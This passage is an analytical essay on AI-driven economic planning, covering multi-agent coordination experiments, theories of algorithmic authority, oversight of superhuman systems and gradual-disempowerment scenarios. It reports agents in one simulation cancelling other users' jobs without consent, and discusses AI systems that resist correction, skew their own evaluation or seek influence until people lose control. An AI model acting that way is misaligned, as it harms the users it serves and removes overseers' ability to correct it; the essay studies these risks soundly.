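Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can flow outward, but expect coordination to favour the centre wherever the units depend heavily on one another. Goldfarb's case depends on many people having access to good AI, and so on competition among the companies that provide it. Goldfarb gives the example of the millions of small sellers on Amazon's marketplace, who make their own business decisions while the platform handles coordination. But like Uber's drivers, they work under rules that somebody else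 can change. Goldfarb also has doubts about drawing conclusions for whole economies from a model of a firm.

### One AI agent or many?

If AI systems planned the economy, the work might still be done either by one central system or by many that each act for a firm or a person. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cited studies from 2025 in which teams of AI agents often did no better than a single agent. Newer experiments have tested agents that work for different people and share a scarce resource.

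*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving every user, called a coordinator, with teams in which each user had a separate agent. In one simulation, four to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible result, a team whose agents could message each other achieved 30%, and a team whose agents couldn't communicate achieved 7%. The corresponding figures for the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 were 32%, 12% and 2%.

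Large teams did worse partly because many agents never did anything. Among Sonnet 5 agents, the share that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16. In another simulation, agents acting for a group of people ordered food or booked a trip together. The coordinator honoured one person's special request about twice as often as the teams did. The agent that placed the order had usually been sent the request, but often ordered before the message arrived.

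Better rules closed some of these gaps. In a simulated clinic with a full calendar, instructions to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from other callers raised the Opus 5 teams' success from 70.5% to 95.3%. The coordinator reached 84.3% without those instructions. The experiments show that separate agents need procedures a single agent can do without, much as a market needs contract law, but they don't show that central control always wins.

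Separate agents can also fail because they are too similar. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 agents built on a GPT model choose between two roads. When the researchers added one sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. The average trip rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching. In mixed groups of 15 agents and five people, the people increasingly took the emptier road. Their trips averaged 44 minutes, compared with 80 for the agents.

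Agents can leave capacity idle even when their information is accurate. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), agents chose between two places to send their jobs without seeing one another's choices. A true report of an earlier success at one place led them to send most requests there. More jobs got done, but some capacity stayed idle.

Hayek's tin users respond to the same price in different ways, but copies of one model with the same information may all respond alike. An economy with a million such agents would be formally decentralised, yet it might lack the variety that makes decentralisation useful.

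All these experiments are tiny compared with an economy. The largest group in the computing simulation had 16 users, and the coordinator could read every request at once, which Hayek said a planner could never do.

### Who chooses the goal?

Paliskara and colleagues knew the best possible result because they had assigned a value to every job. The agents had to infer which jobs mattered most from what the users told them. A national planner would need such values for millions of goods and could not get them by computation.

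Suppose a workshop has 100 hours of labour, a coat takes two hours and a blanket takes one. The workshop can make 50 coats or 100 blankets. If a coat counts for 3 points and a blanket for 1, the best plan is 50 coats, worth 150 points. If a coat counts for only 1.5 points, the best plan is 100 blankets, worth 100 points. The arithmetic is simple in both cases, but whoever sets the points decides whether people get coats or blankets.

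Kantorovich avoided setting points by asking for the largest output in fixed proportions, such as one coat for every three blankets, but somebody still has to choose the proportions. Lange's example of a goal was to maximize national income over a certain period, which requires somebody to choose the period and decide what counts as income.

Some of these choices look like technical details. Cottrell and Cockshott mention a proposed tidal barrage across the River Severn in Britain, which would have produced almost free electricity decades later. Planners usually discount future benefits by a fixed percentage a year. At 8%, electricity worth 100 pounds in 30 years counts for about 10 pounds today, while at 2% it counts for about 55. A planning program could compare thousands of designs for the barrage, but the percentage chosen might rule out all of them.

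Shalizi thinks citizens could vote only on a summary of the plan's goal, because no voter can read a plan with millions of entries. Officials or programs would fill in the details, which also favour some people over others. A vote for "more housing" doesn't settle whether to build flats for students or bungalows for pensioners. A dictator would have the same trouble, since one person can't have a considered opinion about every product either.

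Under Cottrell and Cockshott's proposal, voters decide how much labour goes to investment, public services and personal consumption, and shoppers guide the rest by what they buy. This is the most workable of the proposals here because it asks people only about things they can judge. It also brings back a market for consumer goods, as Lange did. Shalizi sees no substitute for the information that sales give producers, but adds that markets also have a built-in goal, which gives more weight to the wishes of people with more money. That weighting is a choice too, even though nobody has to specify it explicitly.

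### Who makes the factories follow the plan?

A student with a large enough computer might work out an excellent plan for the steel industry, but no steel mill would have to follow it. Cockshott's *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning* (1990) assumes that the planning authorities effectively own all the means of production and can assign them as they like. Under that assumption, the authorities have the power to enforce the plan before the computation starts. The managers of Mrs. Fields shops likewise followed the software because the company could replace them.

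Enforcing a plan means that some people lose things they would rather keep. Cottrell and Cockshott say that their planners must have the right to close failing enterprises, so workers could count on having a job but not on keeping the one they have. A program might identify which mill should close, but a law would still have to specify who may close it and what the workers can do if they think the program is wrong.

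*Worse Together* gives a small example of this power. The software its agents used let any agent cancel another user's jobs. Agents built on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or cut back those jobs without the other side's agreement an average of four to seven times per run. Runs in which this happened usually scored higher, so these groups were better planned by the paper's measure, but some users lost their work to an agent that nobody had put in charge.

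Paliskara and colleagues also added a lead agent to the Claude teams. In some runs only the lead could start or stop jobs, and in others it could only give advice. Teams with either kind of lead did better than teams without one, so a planner can sometimes improve results without any power to enforce its plans. But those agents had little reason to resist, whereas a steel mill owner advised to close the mill would have a lot to lose by doing so.

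## Can an algorithm have a right to direct people?

If a planning program correctly calculates that a steel mill should close, an owner who keeps it open is making a mistake, but it is less clear that she is breaking a duty. She would be breaking one only if the program had legitimate authority, and philosophers have long struggled to explain how even a human ruler could have that. In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz describes the difficulty as justifying "subjecting one's will to that of another". His answer, the service conception, makes authority depend on what it does for the people under it. This supports the view that an algorithm could have authority, because the theory leaves largely open what kind of thing an authority must be.

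### Authority as a service

Suppose farmers in a dry valley share a canal. Each wants enough water for her crops without ruining her neighbours, and needs the reservoir to last until autumn. A program measures the soil, forecasts the weather and tells each farmer when to open her gate.

*Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (Placani, 2021) sets out the three main theses of the service conception. Under the dependence thesis, an authority should base its directions mostly on reasons that already apply to the people it directs. The canal program does this if it schedules water for the sake of the crops, the neighbours and the reservoir, but not if its maker has secretly adjusted it to favour one investor's almond farm.

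Under Raz's normal justification thesis, somebody normally has authority over a person when she would act better on the reasons she already has by treating their directions as binding than by working out what to do herself. If the program is right about the gate on 90 days out of 100 and the farmer would be right on 75, she does better by following it. Raz added an independence condition, that acting well must matter more than deciding for oneself. A program might therefore choose better careers for the farmers' children than the children would, and still have no authority over their careers.

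According to the pre-emption thesis, a direction replaces the reasons behind it rather than adding to them. Raz compared this to a court case, in which the judge's verdict settles the matter once both sides have argued. A binding direction therefore includes an "exclusionary reason", a reason not to act on certain other reasons. If the farmer notices that her leaves look dry, she shouldn't open the gate for that reason, because the program has already accounted for the dryness. Raz thought exclusionary reasons also explained promises, deference to experts, obedience to umpires and other things that Moore lists in *Requiem for a Concept*.

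The numbers help explain why Raz wanted directions to replace reasons. Suppose the farmer and the program disagree on 25 of the 100 days, and the program is right on 20 of those. If she overrules it whenever they disagree, she is back to being right on 75 days. Suppose instead she overrules it only on the five days when she feels most sure, but her confidence is unrelated to who is right. She can expect to gain one right answer and lose four, which leaves her right on 87 days, compared with 90 if she always followed the program.

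Authority of this kind varies from person to person. In Raz's example, a pharmacologist may know more about a drug's safety than the lawmakers who banned it, and so needn't defer to them about it. She should still defer to them on matters she knows less about than they do.

### The case for an algorithm

None of the three theses requires that an authority be human or that people understand how it reaches its directions. As Rost (2026) points out in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, people only need to be able to assess its track record.

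Airliners already carry a program that seems to have a right to direct people. When two planes are on a collision course, a system called TCAS directs one crew to climb and the other to descend. In July 2002, over the German town of Überlingen, TCAS directed a Russian crew to climb while an air traffic controller told them to descend. They followed the controller. The other crew also descended, as their own TCAS directed, and the planes collided, killing 71 people. International rules now require pilots to follow TCAS even if it contradicts the controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. A pilot who stopped to weigh its direction against his own judgment would lose the time and coordination that make TCAS useful.

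Programs can also have advantages over officials in slower work. Danaher mentions understaffed tax agencies, whose employees can't see connections between large sets of financial records. He also discusses the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's argument that automated decisions can protect minorities by leaving less to the discretion of biased officials. Danaher doesn't fully endorse this, because designers can build their own biases into a program, but he thinks careful designers could reduce those biases.

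The case for an algorithm's right to direct people is strongest for tasks where people share a goal, can check the results, and gain from acting together. If a program has long done such a task better than any available official, it is hard to see why the official would meet Raz's conditions for authority and the program would not.

### Can people know that it is reliable?

Raz held that somebody has authority over people only if they can know that the conditions for authority are met. A farmer who obeys a reliable program but cannot find out whether it is reliable is merely lucky. Placani has three doubts about whether people can meet this requirement.

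Placani's first doubt depends on the difference between believing something and accepting it as a basis for action. Raz's test shows that the farmer would do better if she treated the program as an authority. Placani argues that this gives the farmer a reason to act as if the program had authority, but not a reason to believe that it does. Raz's defenders can reply that having authority mostly consists of meeting the test's conditions. A farmer who knows that the program meets them has little left to find out about whether it has authority, though Raz allowed that other moral considerations may matter too. This is a good reply, but only for people who already accept Raz's account.

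Placani also doubts that deciding well can always be weighed against deciding for oneself, since the two may be too different to compare. Raz conceded that in such cases it is undetermined whether a person is subject to authority. Placani's other doubt about values is that people who hold different ones may disagree about what deciding well means. The farmers can mostly avoid both problems, because few of them care about choosing when a gate opens, and they can all see the harvest and the reservoir. They could let a random half of the farms ignore the program for a season and compare the results.

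A program that runs an economy is much harder to test than one that runs a canal. Its results could be compared only with those of other countries or of the past, and people disagree about whether a year with more housing and fewer hospital beds was good. People could therefore know that a program has authority over a canal, but not know whether a far more capable program has authority over an economy.

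Checking an authority is also in tension with obeying it. The farmer must assess whether the program helps her act on her reasons, yet she isn't supposed to act on those reasons herself. She can resolve this by following the schedule all summer and reviewing it in winter.

### Who can demand compliance?

Suppose a retired engineer who understands the canal perfectly sends the farmers messages about when to open their gates. A farmer who ignores the messages is foolish, but the engineer has no right to demand an explanation. Cases like this support Darwall's (2011) objection in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* that Raz's test supplies "reasons of the wrong kind". The benefits of following someone are reasons to follow them, but they don't show that the person may make demands. Darwall agrees with Raz that genuine authority creates exclusionary reasons, but he thinks it does so because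 people are accountable for complying.

Adams builds on Raz in *The Relational Conception of Practical Authority*, but argues that it is often rational to defer to somebody who has no standing to demand it. For example, strangers who tell a smoker in the street to stop may be right about smoking, but the smoker can reasonably ask who they think they are. Adams also argues that a command succeeds only if the listener recognises the speaker's intention to bind her, so an order she takes for a joke fails. By this standard, it is doubtful that the canal program commands anyone, because it is doubtful that it intends anything.

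The best reply is that people can hold one another accountable for following a program. A farmer who opens her gate at the wrong hour takes water from her neighbours, who may demand an explanation. A pilot who ignores TCAS has to answer to the airline and the regulator. On this view, people still have a duty to comply, but it is the neighbours and the regulator who are entitled to demand compliance, and the program only determines what they may demand. An AI agent that could state demands and listen to excuses might come closer to meeting Darwall's condition, but holding the conversation wouldn't by itself entitle it to an answer.

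### Experts and bosses

The political philosopher David Estlund set out an argument for "epistocracy", or rule by those who know best, in order to reject it. In Danaher's version, it runs as follows:

1. Some outcomes of public decisions are better than others, whatever procedure produced them, and they are a standard for judging the procedure.
2. In any society, some people know better than the rest what those outcomes are.
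3. If so, procedures are more likely to be legitimate when those people have all or most of the power to decide.
4. Procedures are therefore more likely to be legitimate when power is in the hands of those who know best.

A good track record might make the second premise easier to defend if it referred to algorithms, but Estlund objects to the third premise, that knowing better by itself gives someone the right to rule. He calls this mistake the expert/boss fallacy. He also requires that a procedure have a justification that people can understand and that nobody could reasonably reject. Citizens who agree that some people know best may still have reason to distrust any particular group that claims to know best.

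In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit more crimes, but required warnings about its limitations. Rost reads the decision as applying Estlund's distinction, since judges could use the program to inform a sentence but not to determine it. Even a perfect prediction wouldn't settle how long someone should spend in prison, because that also depends on what punishment is for.

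Raz can reply that he doesn't infer authority from expertise alone. His test requires that people do better by treating the directions as binding, and often they would do just as well by treating them as advice. Binding directions are most useful when people must act together or have no time to think. Estlund himself accepts authority in such a case. In his example, which Quigley (2023) cites in *Against Deference to Authority*, a flight attendant takes charge after a plane crash. Estlund thinks a passenger would be wrong to refuse her authority, so refusing doesn't free him from his duty to help.

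If an app on the passengers' phones coordinated the rescue equally well, a passenger could hardly ignore it just because it was an app. But the emergency would be short and the goal obvious. People deciding how to run an economy have time to argue about goals, and it isn't obviously wrong for them to reject a particular planner. Estlund's objection therefore leaves room for algorithms with narrow authority, but it is a serious obstacle to arguing that superior knowledge gives a program authority over an economy.

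### Habits of compliance

Quigley accepts that authority should help people act on their reasons, but he doubts that exclusionary reasons are the best way to do it. In one of his examples, a government has sensibly divided the country into districts during a pandemic and banned travel between them. A woman's sick relative lives a few streets away, just across a boundary, and can't get proper care. She is no expert on pandemics, but she knows that the boundary had to go somewhere and that she can help, so it seems right for her to go. Quigley calls this kind of knowledge "accidental expertise". A farmer has it too if she sees a burst pipe flooding her field in a spot where the program has no sensor.

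Raz allowed people to disobey when an authority's mistake is so clear that they don't need to deliberate. Quigley replies that many mistakes are less clear and only arouse suspicion. In early 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advised that masks were useful for medical staff but not for most of the public. People without medical training could see that this made little sense, but they still had to think about what to do. Raz could say that authority lapses in such cases, but then people would have to think through every important and suspicious case to find out whether they were allowed to think it through, and exclusionary reasons would save them little deliberation.

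His alternative is a habit of obedience, like that of a commuter who takes the same route every day without thinking but considers all her options if she sees construction ahead. Suppose the farmer has seen something the program can't measure on five of the 25 days when they disagree, and she is right on four of those five. If she overrules the program only on those five days, she is right on 93 days instead of 90.

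A defender of exclusionary reasons can point out that farmers downstream couldn't plan around the schedule if every farmer departed from it whenever something looked odd. Quigley expects widespread habits, backed by the fear of punishment, to provide enough coordination, and he notes that someone who stops to think may still decide to defer. That seems right for a canal, where a farmer can phone her neighbours, but less convincing for two aircraft seconds from a collision, where even brief deliberation by one crew could be fatal.

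Habits also depend on people noticing when something is wrong. In the automation experiments described earlier, people often missed a program's mistakes even when they had the information to catch them. An opaque program gives them fewer clues. Still, if Quigley is right about most cases, an algorithm's excellent record gives people a good reason to get used to following it, but doesn't give it a right to their obedience.

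### The threat of algocracy

The farmers can judge the canal program by its effects on their own farms. But public authorities use programs to make decisions that people must accept, such as whom to audit or punish. Danaher believes such decisions need both good results and a fair procedure. Considering only results would allow officials to mistreat a witness to reach a more accurate verdict, while considering only procedure would allow a respectful process that predictably led to disaster.

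He calls his argument "the threat of algocracy". It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to take part in them and understand them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems reduces the scope for both.
3. This reliance is therefore a threat to legitimate decision-making.

Danaher bases the first premise on respect for people as moral equals. If a program selects people for tax audits, he thinks they must be able to scrutinise and criticise the factors it uses, not just know that it finds likely tax evaders. He doesn't think they need to follow every calculation.

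For the second premise, Danaher gives the example of Amazon warehouses that store each item wherever there is shelf space, so a novel may sit next to a toaster. The workers know this saves space, but they can't find anything without a computer program. Danaher expects public decisions to become similarly hard to follow. Companies and governments keep many programs secret, machine-learning systems produce their own rules, and programs interact with others that different teams wrote. Even if the designers understand the result, citizens would still be under the power of a small group of experts, which raises Estlund's worry about epistocracy again.

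The first premise is easier to dispute. Few citizens understand a central bank's models or the statistics of a drug trial, and most people don't think this makes the resulting decisions illegitimate. Danaher answers that relying on experts is already a compromise, and that algorithms may make it worse by widening the gap between experts and everyone else. A more plausible premise would require only that someone independent can examine and contest a decision on a citizen's behalf. Many secret or uninterpretable systems would not meet even that requirement.

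Danaher doubts that people could respond by dismantling such systems, because the technology is everywhere and often hard to notice. He also doubts that they should, because the technology helps governments collect taxes and electricity grids use renewable energy.

He then considers four ways to keep the systems while preserving participation. Human review fails if nobody can interpret the program, and if only specialists can, citizens and courts must trust the specialists. Drugs or implants that improved people's reasoning might narrow the gap between experts and other citizens, but modest improvements wouldn't let anyone follow a calculation with billions of components. Citizens could record officials as officials record them, but the recordings wouldn't explain the decisions.

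Finally, people could use their own algorithms to interpret the ones that govern them. Danaher objects that governments and large companies have most of the data, that most people would depend on somebody else to build their algorithm, and that they might simply defer to it. He points to chess teams that paired people with computers, where strong human players sometimes hurt their team by second-guessing the computer too often. He also considers merging human minds with computers, but finds the idea speculative and suspects that the individual whose participation mattered might not survive it.

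Danaher concludes that combining human review with enhancement is the most viable solution, though he isn't optimistic about it. He may underrate personal AI assistants, which were rarer and much less capable when he wrote. A client who can't follow all of her lawyer's reasoning can still use the lawyer to challenge a decision. An AI assistant could help her in the same way, as long as it is independent of the authority she is challenging and she can get the relevant records.

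### Governing by removing options

Suppose the farmers' association installs electronic locks that open each gate only at the scheduled time. Like the residents of Pre-Emptopolis, Lazar's imaginary city, the farmers then have no order to obey or disobey. He calls removing options in advance pre-empting, and distinguishes it from other ways of governing, such as nudging and coercing. (It has nothing to do with Raz's pre-emption thesis, in which a direction replaces reasons.)

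Raz's account doesn't fit the locks well because it explains when people should follow directions, and the farmer has none to follow. Quigley's habits don't help either. A farmer who sees that opening her gate now would save her crop can't open it unless the lock has an emergency release. The locks may save more water than the schedule did, but they also prevent justified exceptions.

Lazar argues that such power is acceptable if it serves justified ends, follows legitimate procedures, and belongs to people with the authority to use it. Power can meet one of these requirements and fail another. Saving water is a justified end, but if the association changed the hours overnight without telling anyone, its procedure would be illegitimate. If the company that made the locks imposed a schedule on its own initiative, it would lack authority even if it saved water and gave everyone a month's notice.

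### Whose right is it?

On some British motorways, software lowers the speed limit when traffic builds up. As with a fixed speed limit, a driver's duty to obey comes from the law, and the software only supplies the number. Albania's Constitutional Court took a similar view of the virtual minister Diella when it held that a technological system can't create or replace a public power.

The valley might have a chain of authorisation too. The farmers elect a committee, the committee adopts a rule that the published schedule is binding, and the program fills in the times. Suppose the committee later votes to drop the program, but nobody turns it off and it keeps sending out schedules as good as before. These schedules now seem to be good advice, whereas the farmers would still have to obey them if the right to direct belonged to the program.

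Good results also can't always determine which program to follow. Two programs might produce equally good schedules, but the canal would run dry if half the farmers followed one and half followed the other. The committee could choose one, or the farmers might come to use the same one without a vote. Each farmer would then have a reason to keep following it because her neighbours rely on her to do so, and Raz could count this as authority. So a program can acquire a kind of authority without anyone authorising it, though a farmer who departed from the schedule would wrong her neighbours, not the program.

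Democracy raises another problem for a test based on results. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that the normal justification thesis doesn't capture the conditions for legitimate democratic authority. Suppose the farmers vote for a schedule slightly worse than the program's because they want Sundays free. Many people would think the vote still binds the minority, since everyone had an equal say.

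Lazar traces people's relations with bots back to the people behind the bots, though he thinks generative AI may change this. For now, then, the right to direct people more plausibly belongs to those who authorise a system than to the system itself. They can pass on only the powers they have, so the committee can't authorise the program to schedule farms in the next valley. If the committee's members can't judge what the program is doing, it may have the real authority even though they keep the formal authority.

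### When the system understands more than its overseers

Rost argues that theories of legitimacy have always assumed that those who govern and those who are governed have roughly comparable minds. A diligent citizen could follow a judge's 200-page opinion, for example. Rost calls this assumption cognitive comparability, and it might not hold for an AI system far more capable than any human institution.

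Rost imagines giving such a system a limited role, like checking whether countries comply with a treaty. Governments keep all their other powers, and people can override or dissolve the arrangement and must renew it periodically. Rost also assumes that the system at least tries to do its job, then assesses it against six conditions that an institution should meet.

| Condition | Main difficulty | What a solution requires |
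|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can't assess reasons they are unable to follow | New theory |
| Freedom from domination | People can't effectively contest something far more capable than they are | New theory |
| Limited scope | Good performance creates pressure to give it more tasks | Better institutions |
| Resilience | Everything depends on a single system | Better institutions |
| Accountability | Overseers can't judge its explanations or performance | Mainly technical progress |
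| Ability to correct it | Nobody has shown how to guarantee that it accepts correction | Mainly technical progress |

The two institutional problems are difficult but familiar. Independent reviewers could enforce the limits of the system's mandate, and several systems could check one another.

The problem of legitimacy depends on why people can't follow the system's reasoning. If they only lack tools to inspect it, the problem is technical, and engineers could provide those tools. But the reasoning may also involve steps that no human could follow even with full access, and Rost thinks no existing theory explains how such reasons could justify power to citizens. The gap in ability between people and the system also makes domination hard to remedy, because people usually reduce domination by reforming an institution, and no reform removes that gap.

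The safeguards may also fail together. If a central bank explains itself badly, its leaders still have to answer legislators' questions and can still lose their jobs. With a far more capable system, all of these checks depend on whether the overseers can judge what it is doing. The track record that Raz relies on could also be hard to judge, because the system might change the world so much that nobody could tell what would have happened without it, or might influence the measures people use to evaluate it.

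One objection is that standards taken from democratic theory are bound to condemn a ruler that people can't understand. Rost replies that the same six conditions give mixed results for existing institutions. That shows the conditions can distinguish between human institutions, but not that any superhuman system could pass. Rost's better reply is to state the democratic assumptions openly and ask, for each failure, whether the fault lies with the system or with the theory.

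Oversight may also require less than comparable minds, because checking a result is often easier than producing it. A farmer who could never have calculated the schedule can see whether the reservoir lasted until autumn. Checking is hardest when results take decades to appear, when the system influences how people measure them, or when people disagree about what counts as success. Rost suggests limiting such a system to areas where people can judge it by its outcomes. Scheduling a canal would qualify, but deciding how much a country should consume now and how much it should invest for future generations probably would not.

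## Could people lose control of an economy without anyone taking it?

Rost imagines governments that deliberately give a capable AI system a role and can argue about the terms beforehand. People might also lose control of an economy through millions of smaller decisions, such as a bakery replacing its bookkeeper with a program. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen even if no AI system sought power and each one did what its owner asked.

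### Why economies have needed people

Economies and governments serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues think their dependence on people matters more. A furniture maker who cares only about money must still pay wages that carpenters will accept and make chairs that households want. Labour has received about 60% of US GDP for over a century, though its share has slipped somewhat since about 2000, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, and even a dictator depends on soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

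Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving, and left people to do others. AI may be able to do nearly all mental work, which would leave displaced workers with fewer other jobs to move into. A company that insisted on human judgment would then be slower and more expensive than its rivals, and might lose its customers to them. Tax and labour law can add to the pressure, because an employer must give a bookkeeper sick leave and a minimum wage but has no such obligations when it uses a program. Students who expect AI to do the accounts may also decide not to train as accountants, which would give firms another reason to buy the program.

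Rising wages wouldn't rule out people losing control of an economy. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages grow while people still do some of the tasks, then collapse before machines can do all of them.

The change could also be sudden for workers even if the technology improves slowly. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of firms that use people and machines, finds that the human share of the work can fall smoothly when firms mix the two. But if some firms use only people and others use only machines, a small improvement in the machines can wipe out the human firms. Suppose human bakeries make a loaf for $2.00 and automated ones make it for $2.05. If the automated bakeries' cost falls to $1.95, they can undercut every human bakery.

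### An island with 1,000 households

Suppose the 1,000 households on an island together earn 100 million dollars a year. Of this, 60 million is wages and 40 million comes from equal shares in the island's firms, so each household has 100,000 dollars. Machines then take over most of the work. Total income rises to 400 million, but wages fall to 20 million. A household's income now depends on who gets the other 380 million.

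| Who gets the machines' income? | Typical household's income | Share of spending that households control |
|---|---|---|
| All households, through equal shares | $400,000 | 100% |
| Ten families who own every firm | $20,000 | 100%, of which the ten families control about 95% |
| The firms, which buy more machines with it | $20,000 | 5% |
| The state takes half and divides it equally among households, and the firms keep the rest | $210,000 | 52.5% |

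Competition can lower wages no matter who owns the machines, but whether households also lose their income and their control over spending depends on ownership. If households own equal shares, they are four times as rich as before and still decide what the island makes.

If ten families own everything, most people lose their influence, but they lose it to other people. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that the danger may be capitalism rather than AI. It quotes Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, who predicts that rich people will use AI to replace workers and adds, "That's not AI's fault".

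When the firms keep the money, it is less clear that anyone is in charge. The firms may still have shareholders, who can vote to receive dividends, but competition favours firms that reinvest. Suppose two firms start out equal. If one pays out half its profits and grows by 5% a year, while the other reinvests everything and grows by 10%, the second will be about four times as large after 30 years. Its shareholders may be content, since they own a larger firm and can take the profits later. They lose control only if they can't make the firm pay when they want the money. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen because AI systems might make decisions that are too fast and too complex for people to oversee.

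The researcher Beren Millidge argues that owning capital doesn't secure power when technology changes quickly. England's landed aristocrats started the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But the entrepreneurs were people too, so the example is better evidence that today's owners of capital could lose power than that humanity could.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. With the state's payments, the islanders suffer only the relative kind, because each household is twice as rich as before but households control only about half of all spending. Disempowerment becomes absolute when people can't meet their basic needs. Suppose a household has 20,000 dollars and spends 10,000 on food and heating. If the firms' demand for land and energy triples those prices, the same food and heating would cost 30,000, more than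 the household has. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that wages could fall below subsistence while the economy grows by 25% a year or more, if companies can add AI workers faster than they can build factories.

### When a government no longer needs taxpayers

The state's payments would solve the islanders' immediate problem, but about 90% of each household's income would then come from the state. Kulveit and colleagues worry that such redistribution makes the state responsible for supporting its citizens just as it comes to need them less. A state funded by taxes on automated firms has less reason to educate people or listen to them, and it gains economic power over them.

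Their comparison is with "rentier states", which live largely on income such as oil revenue. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes a similar argument and proposes taxing the use of AI before governments lose their incentive to do so. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Those two countries are better examples of relative disempowerment, since their citizens can live comfortably and still have little say in government.

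Oil doesn't always have this effect. Norway has put its oil revenue into a state fund since the 1990s and is still one of the world's most democratic countries, but it was already a stable democracy when companies found the oil. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found in 2011 that oil and minerals did not generally push countries towards dictatorship, using long-term data that went back to 1800 for some countries. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that oil did have this effect after the 1970s, when many governments took over the industry from foreign companies. The precedent is therefore some reason to set up the island's payments, and the voters' control over them, before wages fall. The danger may also be greater with AI than with oil, because oil states still need people as soldiers and officials, and AI might replace those too.

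The economy, the state and culture could each make it harder for people to correct the other two. Firms that profit from automation can use the money to lobby against limits on it. Their freedom to invest elsewhere also puts pressure on governments, as Lindblom described. Governments that compete with one another have their own reasons to automate. People who get their news and companionship from AI may find it harder to organise against firms or governments. Kulveit and colleagues propose taxes on AI revenue, required human oversight and AI delegates that represent people's interests, but they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

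People can depend on machines without losing control to them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost both meaningful influence and every realistic means of restoring it. By that standard, the island's parliament could keep its formal right to tax or close the firms and still be powerless if closing them would leave everyone without food.

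### Two earlier versions

The idea that an economy could escape human control without any one system seizing it is older than *Gradual Disempowerment*. Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, described a world in which AI makes people much better at getting what they can measure. A police force might use it to reduce reported crime, for example, when people want less actual crime. Each system pursues the target somebody gave it, while society as a whole drifts away from what people want. (Christiano told a second story too, in which some systems do seek influence.)

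*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by Andrew Critch, describes how competition could cause people to lose control of an economy. In its scenario, software first advises managers and then replaces them, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Automated mines, builders and factories begin to trade mainly with one another, in what Critch calls a "production web". People enjoy cheap goods and see little reason to object. By the time they realise that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, they depend on the companies too much to stop them.

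Critch tells the story again with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and it ends the same way. He compares such a process to a group walking to a restaurant, which keeps going even if one person wanders off or somebody else takes the lead. If the comparison holds, shutting down one dangerous company wouldn't help much because another would take its place, so people would have to change how companies compete.

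Christiano objected that firms loyal to their shareholders could automate just as fully and join the same trade, so it isn't clear why competition would make them act against their owners. This is a serious objection to Critch's ending, in which people die out, because loyal firms would keep the air breathable for their shareholders. Loyalty to shareholders does less to protect people who own no shares. Another reader complained that Critch assumes much of the economy will always adopt the most efficient method, although large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may rebel.

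Carl Shulman, another researcher, doubted that a partial loss of control would last. In a comment on Christiano's essay, he argued that people with fairly reliable AI would immediately use it to build more reliable AI and to undo harms such as manipulation by social media. If they could no longer undo such harms, he thought, they would go on to lose nearly all control. His optimistic case is plausible where people agree on what to undo, but weaker where each firm gains from a practice that hurts everyone else. Good advice alone wouldn't make rivals stop together, just as it wouldn't move the 100 shops to a better payment system.

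### Would people put up with it?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) mainly criticizes *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh for including many pressures that reinforce one another and few that counteract them. Nothing in these scenarios stabilizes human influence, so every loss leads to further losses. Jedlička thinks they treat people as onlookers and technology as the main driver of history.

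He points to the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and to farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. He expects AI to divide societies between people whose livelihoods depend on it and people who lose their jobs or independence because of it. He also expects countries to take different paths, because the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a permanent, global loss of influence, which would require all these paths to lead to the same outcome.

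A prediction can also change what happens. If people believe a powerful technology is coming, they may restrict it or fight over it before it exists. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which such reactions become strong enough to redirect AI development.

Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but mainly to explain why it might fail. They expect AI to help governments predict and stop unrest, and they note that countries that limit AI may fall behind those that don't. Jedlička is right that this leaves out much of the politics, but his own examples don't show that resistance restores control. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites, who failed to get rid of the machines.

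Hollywood's screenwriters did better in 2023. After a 148-day strike, they won a contract under which studios can't require them to use AI. The studios needed new scripts and had no good substitute for the writers. On the island, a general strike could stop most production while people did most of the work, but the firms could easily outlast one when wages were only 5% of income. As people lose income, they are likely to become angrier, but their strikes will hurt employers less. Votes don't lose their value in this way, so elections could remain an effective check for longer if officials carry out the results.

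Jedlička accepts that a government may suppress a revolt and emerge stronger, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for years before an upheaval. His critique is therefore a good reason to doubt that people would lose control smoothly, but a weaker reason to expect them to keep it. Conflict might even speed up automation if a frightened government bought machines to replace soldiers it no longer trusted.

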